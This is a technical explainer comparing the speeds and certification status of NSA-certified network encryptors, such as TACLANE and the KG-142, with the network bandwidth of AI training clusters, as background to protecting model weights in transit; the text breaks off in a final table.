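# Government high-assurance encryptors and the bandwidth of AI training networks

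## What high-assurance encryptors and training networks are

A high-assurance encryptor is a device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has certified to protect classified information. For network traffic, it is usually an inline network encryptor, a separate box in the network path that encrypts everything leaving a protected network. Governments and their contractors install these boxes in pairs, one at each end of a line they do not trust, and send classified traffic between them. Two often-mentioned products are TACLANE, a family from the defense contractor General Dynamics Mission Systems, and the KG-142, from the satellite company Viasat. Such boxes are already used in data centers. According to Viasat (2025), the KG-142 has been in service on government cloud and transport networks since 2017.

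An AI training cluster is a large group of accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of machine learning, wired together to work on one model at once. Training produces the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and pieces of the weights continually cross the cluster's cables. People who write security standards for AI data centers therefore want the traffic on those cables encrypted, and certified government encryptors are an obvious candidate.

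### One packet, from red to black and back

Engineers call the unencrypted side of an encryptor the red side and the encrypted side the black side. Suppose a server on a red network in one building sends a packet to a server on a red network across town, over a telephone company's fiber. The sending server runs no special software. It sends an ordinary packet, which arrives at the encryptor's red port.

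What happens next depends on the network layer at which the encryptor works. HAIPE (High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor) is the NSA specification for encryptors that work on internet-protocol packets, at Layer 3. Its civilian relative is IPsec, whose packet format, set out in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005), is a good guide to how a HAIPE encryptor handles a packet. The encryptor finds the security association, which is the set of keys and settings it shares with the encryptor at the far end, and encrypts the whole packet, including the original addresses. It places two 4-byte fields before the ciphertext: an index that the far encryptor uses to find the same security association, and a sequence number. After the ciphertext it adds an integrity check value, a short code that nobody can compute without the key. It then adds a new outer header with the addresses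 of the two encryptors and sends the packet, now somewhat longer, out through the black port.

Routers on the black network forward the encrypted packet like any other. Someone tapping the fiber sees two encryptors exchanging what looks like random data, but can also see how much they send and when, which can be informative. The receiving encryptor reverses the steps. It uses the index to find the security association, then discards the packet if its sequence number has already arrived, since someone may be replaying a recording, or if the check value is wrong. Otherwise, it decrypts the packet and sends the original out through its red port.

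The check value is needed because, as Kent warns, encryption alone generally defends only against passive eavesdroppers, and an attacker who can alter packets in transit may sometimes break the secrecy as well.

The usual way to get both protections together is AES-GCM. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key K. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) never feeds the message itself to the cipher. It encrypts a counter, joined to a number N that is unique to the packet, and combines the result with the message bit by bit:

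C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(N, i)

Here P_i is the i-th 16-byte block of the message, C_i is the matching block of ciphertext, and ⊕ is exclusive-or. To compute the check value, GCM uses the ciphertext blocks, plus any header that has to stay readable, as the coefficients of a polynomial. It evaluates the polynomial at a secret point derived from K and masks the result with one more output of the cipher. Each block can be encrypted without the result of the previous one, so a chip designer can increase speed by adding AES circuits in parallel. This is much of why it is practical to encrypt fast links at line rate, meaning without slowing them down.

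GCM is unsafe if N ever repeats under the same key. An eavesdropper can then combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the cipher's output, which leaves the exclusive-or of the two messages. Forging check values also becomes feasible. So encryptors number their packets and have to change keys before the numbers run out.

The other family of high-assurance boxes works one layer down, on Ethernet frames (Layer 2), and builds on MACsec, the IEEE 802.1AE standard for encrypting them. As Common Criteria's *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption* describes, two MACsec devices first exchange key-agreement messages, and each checks that the other is an authorized peer. They then agree on a key and a cipher, and set up one security association for sending and one for receiving, after which protected frames can cross the untrusted link. According to IEEE's *802.1AE*, the standard dates from 2006 and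 gained AES-GCM with 256-bit keys in 2011 and longer packet numbers in 2013, so that one key could protect more than 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) frames. A 100 Gb/s link full of 1,500-byte frames sends roughly 8 million of them a second, so it would reach the 2^32 limit in under nine minutes.

A high-assurance Layer 2 encryptor of this kind is called an Ethernet Data Encryption (EDE) device. Seaman (2013), in *Ethernet Data Encryption (EDE) devices*, described it for the IEEE's standards group as a frame forwarder with two physical ports, an unprotected red one and a black one protected by MACsec. Many ordinary switches can also run MACsec, but Seaman argued that a separate two-port device can leave filtering, traffic management and other extras to neighboring devices. It then runs little enough code that validating it is feasible.

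IEEE's *802.1AEcg-2017* (2017) added EDEs to the standard. IEEE uses the name for any box of this design, while government buyers mean the NSA-certified ones, for which EDE-CIS is the interoperability specification. MACsec leaves the hardware addresses on each frame readable because switches along the way need them, whereas a HAIPE tunnel hides the red addresses but makes the packet longer.

### What the certificate covers

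Such equipment was labeled Type 1 for decades, and older documents use only that term. The April 2010 edition of the Committee on National Security Systems' *CNSSI No. 4009*, the US government's glossary for classified systems, defines a Type 1 product as equipment that the NSA has classified or certified "for encrypting and decrypting classified and sensitive national security information". That edition marked the entry as a candidate for deletion, and the 2015 edition omits it. Vendors still use both terms. Viasat writes "high-assurance (formerly Type 1)", and General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE Network Encryption* uses "high assurance" at the top of the page and "Type 1" further down.

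Outsiders know much less about the tests than about the cipher. *What is NSA Type 1 Encryption?* (2021), by the defense electronics company Curtiss-Wright, describes the requirements as very strict and classified. The list that circulates in public, for instance on Fandom's *Type 1 product*, covers cryptography, correct function, tamper resistance, stray emissions, and the security of manufacture and distribution. Fandom is a user-edited wiki and therefore a weak source, but the official glossaries have entries on much of the same ground, and those give a fair picture of the tests.

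Red/black separation shapes the hardware most. The current definition, which NIST's *RED/BLACK concept* reproduces from the 2022 glossary, requires that circuits, components and equipment handling classified plain text be separate from those handling unclassified signals. In an encryptor, this means user data should have no path from the red port to the black port except through the cryptography. A software fault in an ordinary router can send a packet out of the wrong port, and separate hardware is meant to stop such a fault from putting plain text on the black side. O'Reilly's *Tactical Networks Layers* lists this hardware separation among the differences between HAIPE and commercial IPsec.

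*Ethernet Data Encryption device (EDE) interoperability* (Seaman, 2015) points out that some encryptors are small enough to steal, and that designers should make it uneconomic to extract the keys from a stolen one. The government term for tamper protection is "quadrant", and a typical design erases its keys when somebody opens the case. Many encryptors also need a cryptographic ignition key, a removable token that unlocks the secure mode. An alarm circuit can cut off transmission when it detects a failure in the cryptography.

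Electronics also leak information through the faint radio signals and power-line ripples that currents inside a chip produce. If these signals vary with the plaintext, an attacker can recover it without breaking the cipher. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study and control of these emanations. Commercial switch makers have to meet limits on radio interference, which is a different and much easier requirement.

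The keys come from the government too. The 2010 glossary defines a Type 1 key as one generated and distributed under the auspices of the NSA. According to the Committee on National Security Systems, facilities under NSA oversight produce keys, accounts inside each agency or contractor manage them, and local holders load them into equipment with an electronic fill device. Curtiss-Wright says that "Type 1" refers only to products, not keys, which contradicts the 2010 glossary. The difference matters little to a buyer, because under either definition the encryptor can be used for classified data only "when appropriately keyed".

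Each box is also usually a Controlled Cryptographic Item. It may be unclassified while it holds no key, but it moves through the same control system as other cryptographic material so that someone can always account for it. An authorized manager issues it in exchange for a receipt, and Curtiss-Wright mentions serious consequences for losing one. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) created a lighter category to reduce the administrative burden for equipment that protects information up to Secret, but equipment that protects Top Secret traffic doesn't qualify. The bookkeeping is tedious for an embassy with two encryptors, and a data center with thousands would need a permanent department to do it.

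A private AI developer cannot simply order these encryptors. Curtiss-Wright's *NSA Type 1 Encryption* (2023) classifies them as government off-the-shelf products, whose sale the government controls. According to an earlier account from the company, they are available to US government users, their contractors and federally sponsored activities outside government, subject to arms-export rules. The NSA runs an alternative, Commercial Solutions for Classified, in which two independent layers of commercial encryption replace one certified encryptor.

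### The five networks of a training cluster

A training cluster contains several networks that serve the same machines but differ so much in speed and exposure that each has to be considered separately.

The fastest is the scale-up network, which joins accelerators within a rack or similar unit. Nvidia's NVLink is the best-known example. When a layer of the model is too big for one accelerator, engineers split it across several, which must then exchange partial results at every layer of every training step. Much of the traffic is activations, the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer. It can also include slices of the weights, depending on how the engineers have divided the model. Both would be useful to a thief, but the cables are short and mostly stay inside the rack, so tapping them requires physical access to the rack or an implant in it.

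The scale-out network joins those units across the whole cluster, over InfiniBand or Ethernet. It relies on RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine write into another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Groups of accelerators work through different portions of the training data, and after each step they have to average their gradients, the proposed corrections to the weights. In one common arrangement, fully sharded training, no accelerator stores the whole model, and each fetches the missing weights from its peers just before it needs them. A tap on one server's scale-out links could therefore capture most of the model in a single step. The thief would still have to work out which bytes belong where, which is tedious but within the abilities of a state intelligence service.

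The storage network is the most convenient place for an eavesdropper to copy the model. It carries training data in and checkpoints out. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, usually with the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training program needs to resume. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter has 2 terabytes of weights, and a checkpoint contains them as complete, labeled files, ready to load. A tap on this network can collect the entire model at the next save, even if it has recorded nothing for hours.

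The front-end network carries ordinary data-center traffic, including job scheduling, monitoring, software updates and engineers' logins, and often connects to the internet. The weights may hardly appear on it during training, but a thief could use it to capture passwords and administrative sessions that give access to everything else, or to send out files stolen elsewhere. On all five networks, link encryption protects against a tap on the cable but not against an intruder on a red-side server, who can read the data before it reaches the encryptor.

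Finally, the links between buildings and between sites carry copies of checkpoints and datasets. If one training run spans several sites, they also carry gradients or weights. These cables cross the facility boundary, the edge of the physically protected space, and outsiders can tap them beyond it, for example in a duct under a public road. Governments developed inline encryptors to protect this kind of link, so this is their most natural use in a training network.

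### Bits, bytes and both directions

Matching an encryptor to a network link means reading two specification sheets, and their units are easy to confuse. Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, each of which is eight bits. Full-duplex throughput is the speed in each direction when data flows both ways simultaneously. Aggregate throughput is the sum of both directions, so it is twice the full-duplex figure.

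General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Compare TACLANE Encryptors* (2015) lists the TACLANE-C175N, a small encryptor, at 100 Mb/s full-duplex and 200 Mb/s aggregate. The two figures describe the same capacity, since the aggregate adds both directions together. A 1-gigabyte file is 8,000 megabits and travels in one direction, so sending it takes 80 seconds. Using the aggregate figure gives 40 seconds, and also mistaking megabits for megabytes gives 5, which is too low by a factor of 16.

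Encryptor makers quote speeds differently. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* lists the device at up to 200 Gb/s aggregate, which is 100 Gb/s in each direction, while General Dynamics Mission Systems quotes full-duplex speeds for its current TACLANE range. Conventions also differ for training clusters. Ethernet and InfiniBand speeds are given in bits per second for each direction, whereas Nvidia normally gives NVLink bandwidth in bytes per second with both directions added together.

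A planner can compare the two sets of figures when both are in gigabits per second in one direction. The planner then has to decide which of the five networks could carry certified encryption, and what that would add in boxes, power, delay and custody.

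## Finding an encryptor's real speed and certification status

Nearly all public information about these encryptors' speeds comes from the companies that sell them. The stated speeds are mostly reliable once the reader knows which direction, port or chassis they refer to. Certification status is harder to determine because a company can advertise a certified encryptor and an unfinished one on the same page in much the same words.

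### Reading the speed off a data sheet

The TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) is the fastest HAIPE device that General Dynamics sells. An older copy of General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor* advertises "20 Gb/s throughput speed", while the current copy gives 10 Gb/s full-duplex. Both figures describe the same device. The data sheet on the older page labels the 20 Gb/s as aggregate, so the company has only stopped adding the two directions together.

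An encryptor cannot send more in one direction than its port can carry, so the port speed is a check on its quoted throughput. The TACLANE-10G, for example, takes SFP+ transceivers, the usual plug-in modules for 10 Gb/s fiber. But actual throughput can be well below the port speed. Viasat (2025) sells a small encryptor, the KG-250X, with a 100 Mb/s port and 200 Mb/s of aggregate throughput, which is full port speed in both directions. The related KG-250X-G has a 1 Gb/s port but only 400 Mb/s of aggregate throughput. With equal traffic both ways, that is 200 Mb/s in each direction, a fifth of the port speed. On a busy gigabit link, it would connect at full speed and then lose packets.

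Some entries contradict themselves. General Dynamics Mission Systems' comparison of its range lists the TACLANE-FLEX at up to 1 Gb/s full-duplex and up to 1 Gb/s aggregate, but 1 Gb/s in each direction is 2 Gb/s aggregate. General Dynamics' September 2023 data sheet, *TACLANE® Family of Network Encryptors*, also gives 1 Gb/s full-duplex, so the aggregate figure should probably be 2 Gb/s. Anyone who needs the full rate should check before ordering.

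The rating of a modular encryptor's whole chassis is easy to mistake for the speed of one port. The TACLANE-ASP (Adaptable Security Platform, KG-185B) is a chassis one rack unit (1U, 1.75 inches) high that holds up to two encryption modules. According to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*, an ES100 module encrypts up to 100 Gb/s each way and an ES400 up to 400 Gb/s. The advertised 800 Gb/s is the combined speed of two ES400 modules. A data center with a single 800 Gb/s Ethernet link would have to split the traffic across two 400 Gb/s links before encrypting it, because one module can't encrypt the full 800 Gb/s.

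The KG-142 has a similar catch. It can run one, two or four 10 Gb/s ports, or a single 100 Gb/s port. Viasat promotes it as having the encryption power of ten 10 Gb/s encryptors, which is true of its total capacity. But replacing ten old encryptors on ten 10 Gb/s circuits would take three KG-142s at each end, or switches to merge the circuits into one 100 Gb/s link.

Comparisons between vendors are misleading when one speed is aggregate and the other is full-duplex. Viasat advertises its next encryptor at 3.2 Tb/s aggregate per rack unit, while General Dynamics lists the ASP at 800 Gb/s full-duplex. Viasat's figure is four times as high, but it counts both directions. Its speed in one direction is 1,600 Gb/s, twice the ASP's. Third parties add to the confusion by omitting the label. Defense Advancement's trade directory entry, *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor*, lists "up to 200 Gbps throughput"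 without saying in its headline that the figure is aggregate, so a reader would naturally assume the device runs at 200 Gb/s in each direction.

The speed to record is the rate in one direction through one port, with the chassis total kept separately for working out how much rack space is needed.

### The devices in common units

The table compares the main devices on that basis and gives each one's status as of December 2026. Sizes and power for the TACLANE range come from General Dynamics' comparison, and the module speeds match those in General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series Enterprise Security Solutions*, a page from April 2026. For the KG-530 and KG-350, the aggregate is twice the announced speed. A dash marks a figure missing from the product pages and announcements.

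| Device | Layer | Full-duplex | Aggregate | Size | Power | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-Micro (KG-175D) | 3 (HAIPE) | 100 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s | Three across a rack | 25 W | Certified; introduced 2007 |
| TACLANE-Nano (KG-175N) | 3 (HAIPE) | 100 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s | Four across a rack | 5 W | Certified October 2019 |
| TACLANE-C175N | 3 (HAIPE) | 100 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s | Four across a rack | 5 W | Certified December 2022, up to Secret |
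| TACLANE-FLEX (KG-175F) | 3 (HAIPE) | 1 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s (listed as 1) | Three across a rack | 32 W typical | Certified July 2017 |
| TACLANE-1G (KG-175G) | 3 (HAIPE) | 1 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s | Two across a rack | 40 W | Certified by 2023 |
| TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) | 3 (HAIPE) | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | 2U | 210 W typical | Certified April 2015 |
| KG-530 | 1 (SONET) | 40 Gb/s | 80 Gb/s | – | – | Certified before 2015 |
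| Raytheon KG-350 | 2 (Ethernet) | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | – | – | Certified July 2016 |
| TACLANE-ES10 (KG-185A) | 2 (EDE) | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | 1U, half width | 22.5 W | Certified October 2023 |
| Viasat KG-142 | 2 (EDE) | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | 1U | – | Certified; in service since 2017 |
| TACLANE-ASP, two ES100 modules | 2 (EDE) | 200 Gb/s (100 per module) | 400 Gb/s | 1U | – | Offered; no public certificate found |
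| TACLANE-ASP, two ES400 modules | 2 (EDE) | 800 Gb/s (400 per module) | 1.6 Tb/s | 1U | – | Offered; no public certificate found |
| Viasat next-generation EDE | 2 (EDE) | 1.6 Tb/s per rack unit | 3.2 Tb/s per rack unit | Same as current model | – | In development; announced July 2025 |

The KG-530 encrypts SONET (Synchronous Optical Networking), the older system that telephone companies built for long-distance fiber. Shephard Media's *General Dynamics' NSA-certified encryptor update* reports that it was certified at a full 40 Gb/s, up to four times the speed of existing encryptors. The report is undated, but it gives the maker's name as General Dynamics C4 Systems, which went out of use on January 1, 2015, so a 40 Gb/s encryptor was certified before the TACLANE-10G was. The KG-530 is little use to an AI data center, because the links there carry Ethernet and InfiniBand.

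Power per bit has changed as much as speed. The TACLANE-10G draws 210 watts to encrypt 10 Gb/s each way, or 21 watts per Gb/s. The ES10, certified eight years later, encrypts the same 10 Gb/s on 22.5 watts, and two of them fit side by side in half the height of one TACLANE-10G. Some of the improvement comes from eight years of better chips and some from the simpler job of a Layer 2 device, but the published figures don't separate the two.

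Viasat promises that its next device will have 16 times the bandwidth of its current generation and an estimated 60% power saving in the same footprint. The device is hard to place on this scale because the saving could be per box or per bit. If it is per box, the new encryptor will draw less than half the power of a KG-142. If it is per bit, the encryptor will draw 6.4 times as much (16 × 0.4) and need more cooling.

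### What counts as certified

Certification determines whether agencies can buy an encryptor. The NSA's certification of the TACLANE-10G in April 2015 authorized US government organizations to order it, according to General Dynamics (2015). Raytheon could likewise start selling its KG-350 as soon as the NSA certified it (Peck, 2016). An encryptor that works in a laboratory still can't be used for classified traffic until it is certified.

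The best public evidence of certification is a dated announcement that names the model and states that the NSA has certified it. General Dynamics regularly publishes these, including notices for the TACLANE-FLEX (General Dynamics, 2017), the TACLANE-Nano (General Dynamics Mission Systems, 2019) and the TACLANE-C175N (carried in ASDNews, *GDMS' New TACLANE-C175N CHVP Encryptor Receives NSA Certification*, 2022). The notices also give the highest classification the device may protect. The C175N is certified only up to Secret, so it can't carry Top Secret traffic whatever its speed.

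Other phrases sound like certification but mean less. "EDE-CIS compliant" means that a device follows the interoperability specification, so it can work with another maker's encryptor. "Certifiable" means that the maker intends the device to pass. "Designed for protection of" Top Secret information describes only a purpose. General Dynamics used that phrase for the ES10 in its September 2023 data sheet, while the certified models in the same row were listed with just their classification levels. The certificate came a month later, as the company announced in General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A*. Still, neither the presence nor the absence of such phrases proves much. General Dynamics Mission Systems' later product page, *TACLANE-ES10 (KG-185A) Encryptor*, calls the device NSA certified near the top and "designed to protect" classified information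 in the list of features.

A claim that a product family is certified may not apply to every configuration. In November 2025 General Dynamics Mission Systems described TACLANE as a family of NSA-certified encryptors spanning 100 Mb/s to 800 Gb/s. The family includes certified encryptors and spans those speeds, but this doesn't establish that the NSA has certified the 800 Gb/s configuration.

Product timelines are no more reliable. A General Dynamics Mission Systems history of the range dates the TACLANE-10G to 2014, but the device's certificate dates from April 2015. Certification can also take a while, even for a small, slow device. General Dynamics (2018) planned to submit the 5-watt, 100 Mb/s TACLANE-Nano to the NSA in the last quarter of 2018, and the certificate came roughly a year later, in October 2019.

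Government catalogs help a little. NATO publishes a catalog of approved security products, and its entry *KG-142* lists Viasat's encryptor for information up to NATO SECRET, with an approval reference from 2021. The same page warns that the list is incomplete and that there is a backlog, so a missing entry doesn't show that a product lacks approval. The US Defense Department has its own approved products list for equipment on its networks, but this approval is separate from an NSA certificate. SafeNet Assured Technologies (2018) announced that its CN9000 series had joined that list and called it the first commercially available "high assurance 100 Gbps Ethernet Encryptor" to support every network layout without losing bandwidth. The announcement doesn't mention protecting classified information with NSA-certified equipment, though a hurried reader could easily assume the CN9000 belongs in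 the same category as the KG-142.

A buyer should start from the government designation, such as KGV-185C, because trade names cover several products. The buyer should then find the dated notice for that designation and check its classification level. If there is no notice, the buyer's government sponsor should ask the maker or the NSA for the certificate, and should not treat the device as certified in the meantime.

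### Whether the NSA has certified the ES100 and ES400

The 800 Gb/s rating goes back to a contract that General Dynamics announced in May 2022. The NSA had hired the company to design, develop, test and deliver a "certifiable" 400 Gb/s encryption solution compliant with EDE-CIS. The winning design was the ASP chassis with the ES400 module. General Dynamics wrote that a fully populated chassis would reach 1.6 Tb/s aggregate, more than eight times the speed of "any other certified encryptor today". The comparison is nearly correct, since 1.6 Tb/s is exactly eight times the 200 Gb/s aggregate of the KG-142, which also occupies one rack unit. But the word "other" could lead readers to think the ES400 was already certified, when the contract was to design it.

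In October 2023, when the ES10 was certified, General Dynamics wrote that the ES100 and ES400 "will soon follow". Three months later, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *High Assurance Encryptor Manufacturer Announces Unique KMI-Enabled Product Offering* (2024) described the ASP and the ES100 as "currently in development" and didn't mention the ES400. The product history also dates from January 2024, according to its document number, but it already lists the chassis and both modules under 2024, so those dates must have been planned ones.

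By November 2024, General Dynamics Mission Systems was promoting the chassis and modules as the "fastest EDE encryptor ever" in its brochure *TACLANE Portfolio Grows as the Threat Evolves* (2024), which doesn't state that the NSA had certified them. The company's 2026 product page advertises them at up to 800 Gb/s and eight times the speed of any available Ethernet encryption, but lists no certificate for either module.

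There is some evidence that the hardware exists and works. In May 2025 the company added support for release 1.2v1 of the ASP to its management software, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *GEM® One Enterprise Encryptor Manager Release 2.6* (2025), and companies don't usually write management software for hardware they haven't built. The operator training course also covers the ES10 and ES100, though not the ES400. The course is weaker evidence, because the company was already listing the ES100 in it before registration had opened.

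By contrast, AFCEA's *The Encryption Gap*, a sponsored article from General Dynamics, promotes the range at up to 800 Gb/s and says the company uses "pre-production demonstrations" to check that the equipment fits before a customer rolls it out. That may mean only that customers try units before their own deployment goes live, but it is an odd phrase for a product already in wide service.

In July 2026, Viasat still called the KG-142 the "first and only fielded" certified encryptor of its speed and type on its website. The page is probably out of date, so it doesn't settle whether the KG-142 is still the only one. NATO's catalog entry, last updated in April 2022, opens with the same sentence, so at least some of Viasat's text is more than four years old. Viasat also has little reason to update a claim that favors it.

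As of December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that the NSA has certified the ES100 or the ES400, and no public account of either in operational use. This is some evidence that neither is certified, because General Dynamics has announced certificates for much slower devices, including two that run at 100 Mb/s, and would have more reason to announce one for a 400 Gb/s module. It isn't conclusive, since the first customer might be an intelligence agency that prefers no publicity. The ES100 is probably either close to certification or already certified without an announcement, with the ES400 further behind. A planner should treat each as offered but uncertified until General Dynamics produces a certificate for it.

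The commonly cited limit of about 100 Gb/s is therefore still the highest speed with a publicly documented NSA certificate, but vendors now offer four times that speed per module and eight times per rack unit.

Viasat's next encryptor, a 3.2 Tb/s device, is at an earlier stage. In July 2025, Viasat announced that the US government had chosen the company to develop, certify and sustain the device under a multi-million-dollar contract, awarded without competition, that lets the government place orders over time. Viasat had won the contract about a year earlier, between April and September 2024 (the first half of its 2025 fiscal year). The announcement gives no delivery date, and Viasat warns in the legal notice that the technology may not arrive on schedule or perform as expected. General Dynamics' contract for the ES400 has run for more than four and a half years without a public certificate.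 At the same pace, Viasat's device would still be uncertified at the end of 2028.

### How fast the speeds have grown

General Dynamics' first TACLANE ran at 10 Mb/s in 2000. By 2006 the company had added 100 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s models, and the TACLANE-10G reached 10 Gb/s in 2015. That is a thousandfold increase in 15 years, or about 58% a year.

The rate since then depends heavily on what one counts. If S₀ is the starting speed, S₁ the final speed and t the number of years between them, the annual growth rate is

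g = (S₁ / S₀)^(1/t) − 1

From the TACLANE-10G's certificate in April 2015 to December 2026, t is about 11.7 years. Among devices with a publicly known certificate, the speed in one direction rose from 10 to 100 Gb/s over that period, or 22% a year. Including the ES400 module raises the end point to 400 Gb/s and the rate to 37%. Counting the full ASP chassis gives 80 times the original speed and 46% a year, but this compares two modules with one TACLANE-10G. A pessimistic estimate could instead start from the KG-530's 40 Gb/s and end at 100 Gb/s, which gives 8% a year.

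The average of 22% a year also hides how uneven the growth was. Viasat's customers had the KG-142 by 2017, so the whole increase in certified speed happened in roughly the first two years. The public record shows no certified encryptor faster than 100 Gb/s in the nine years since. Speeds in this market rise in large steps, about when the government pays for a new design, so a planner can't extrapolate the average rate to predict what will be on sale in 2028.

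### Why HAIPE stayed at 10 Gb/s

The top speed of HAIPE encryptors has not increased since 2015. General Dynamics still advertises the TACLANE-10G as the fastest HAIPE encryptor. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE®-10G (KG-175X) Product Update Description* (2022) describes a June 2022 update that added web-based management and support for up to 4,095 manually configured security associations but did not change the encryptor's speed.

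Part of the reason is the work that a HAIPE device does on each packet. The TACLANE-10G's data sheet lists 4,096 security associations and 16,000 simultaneous destination hosts. For every packet from the red side, the device must find the remote encryptor that serves the destination and check that adding a new header won't make the packet too long for the route. It also handles routing messages, multicast groups and the discovery of other HAIPE devices. An Ethernet encryptor on a point-to-point link has only one peer, so it has almost nothing to look up.

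The time available for this shrinks quickly as links get faster. The smallest Ethernet frame takes up 84 bytes on the wire, including the gap before the next frame. At 10 Gb/s, 14.9 million such frames can arrive each second, or one every 67 nanoseconds. At 400 Gb/s, one can arrive every 1.7 nanoseconds, and the encryptor must keep up in both directions. At low speeds the extra work hardly matters. Viasat's *KG-255X* (2024) describes a single box, rated at 2 Gb/s aggregate, that can work as either a HAIPE or an Ethernet encryptor.

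HAIPE's longer packets also use some extra bandwidth, but this explains less of the difference in encryptor speeds than vendors suggest. Shephard Media's *KG-350 encryptor Type-1 certified* reports that encrypting at Layer 2 gives up to 45% more throughput. A gain that large is plausible only for very short packets, such as those of a phone call, because the added header is about the same length whatever the size of the packet. With full-size 1,500-byte packets, the saving is a few percent. Even 45% would not account for the tenfold gap between the TACLANE-10G and the KG-142.

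Demand probably explains HAIPE's lower speeds better than engineering does. HAIPE is for traffic that must cross a routed network run by someone else, and much of that traffic comes from ships, vehicles, embassies and command posts with slow connections. General Dynamics (2014) announced that it had delivered its 100,000th TACLANE-Micro, a 100 Mb/s device. Its HAIPE models certified since the TACLANE-10G run at 1 Gb/s or less, and the company markets them as small, light and easy to handle. Customers who need hundreds of gigabits per second are mostly joining data centers over fiber they own or lease, where Layer 2 encryption is enough. The contracts announced by General Dynamics in 2022 and Viasat in 2025 are both for Ethernet encryptors.

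## Measuring the bandwidth of a training cluster

The fastest encryptor with a publicly documented certificate handles 100 Gb/s. Each of the newest Nvidia accelerators has 16 times that much scale-out bandwidth, and a frontier cluster may have 100,000 accelerators or more. The actual traffic during training can be far below these link speeds. It depends on the model, the size of each training step and the number of machines sharing the work.

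### Bandwidth per accelerator

Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies are installing large numbers of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators from the Blackwell Ultra generation. Nvidia's NVLink product page lists 1.8 TB/s per accelerator and 130 TB/s per rack for this generation's scale-up network. The research firm SemiAnalysis confirms that the 1.8 TB/s counts both directions, so the bandwidth in each direction is 7.2 Tb/s per accelerator and about 520 Tb/s per rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) lists an 800 Gb/s network card for the scale-out network.

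The next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 accelerators and is now in full production. Nvidia originally advertised 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per accelerator, but *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that the company had quietly lowered the specification. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, lists reductions from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per accelerator and from 260 to 216 TB/s per rack. The NVLink product page still shows the old figures, marked as preliminary, so anyone who plans from it will overestimate the bandwidth by a fifth. The new figure of 3 TB/s per accelerator is equivalent to 12 Tb/s in each direction.

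The same revision raised the rack's network bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, probably because Nvidia changed what it counts. The old figure equals 1.6 Tb/s per accelerator in each direction, which matches the network cards described in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a text that a reseller reposted and attributed to WWT. Each tray of four accelerators also has an 800 Gb/s BlueField card for storage and front-end traffic. Adding a quarter of that card's bandwidth to each accelerator's gives 1.8 Tb/s, and 72 accelerators at that speed, counted in both directions, total exactly 32.4 TB/s. The scale-out speed is therefore still 1.6 Tb/s per accelerator. StorageReview gives it as 1.6 TB/s, which is eight times too high.

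Nvidia plans to follow this in 2027 with Rubin Ultra, which puts 144 accelerators in a new rack called Kyber. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* gives an early plan of 1.5 PB/s of NVLink and 115 TB/s of network bandwidth per rack. If both figures add the two directions together, each accelerator would have about 42 Tb/s of scale-up and 3.2 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth in each direction. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) expects NVLink only to double from the original Rubin figure, to 29 Tb/s. SemiAnalysis expects the rack to slip to 2028 because of a circuit board problem, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. Nvidia denied this a day later, according to Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*.

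Google's designs have a much larger scale-up network. The TPU 8t, Google's accelerator for training, comes in pods of 9,600 chips (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 2026). The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip links directly to six neighbors and the ends of every row join up. A pod fills 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so many of its scale-up cables must run between racks, while NVLink's stay inside one. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists 19.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth for the sister chip, which is designed for inference, twice that of the previous generation. The TPU 8t's bandwidth also doubled, so it is probably 19.2 Tb/s too, though it isn't clear whether Google adds the two directions together.

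Google has built a dedicated scale-out network called Virgo, which joins 134,000 TPU 8t chips with 47 Pb/s of bisection bandwidth. Bisection bandwidth is the maximum rate at which traffic can cross between the two halves of a network. With 67,000 chips on each side, 47 Pb/s is about 700 Gb/s per chip each way if the figure covers one direction, or 350 Gb/s if it covers both.

A builder can also assemble the networks from standard Ethernet parts. Broadcom (2026) offers the Thor Ultra, an 800 Gb/s network card, and switch chips of 51.2 Tb/s for scale-up networks and 102.4 Tb/s for scale-out. Dell's *Understanding LLM GPUs Clusters Fabrics Traffic For Networkers* recommends 400 to 800 Gb/s per accelerator on the scale-out network, with 1.6 Tb/s now emerging.

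| Hardware | Scale-up per accelerator, one direction | Accelerators on one scale-up network | Scale-out per accelerator, one direction | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 7.2 Tb/s | 72 (one rack) | 800 Gb/s | In wide use |
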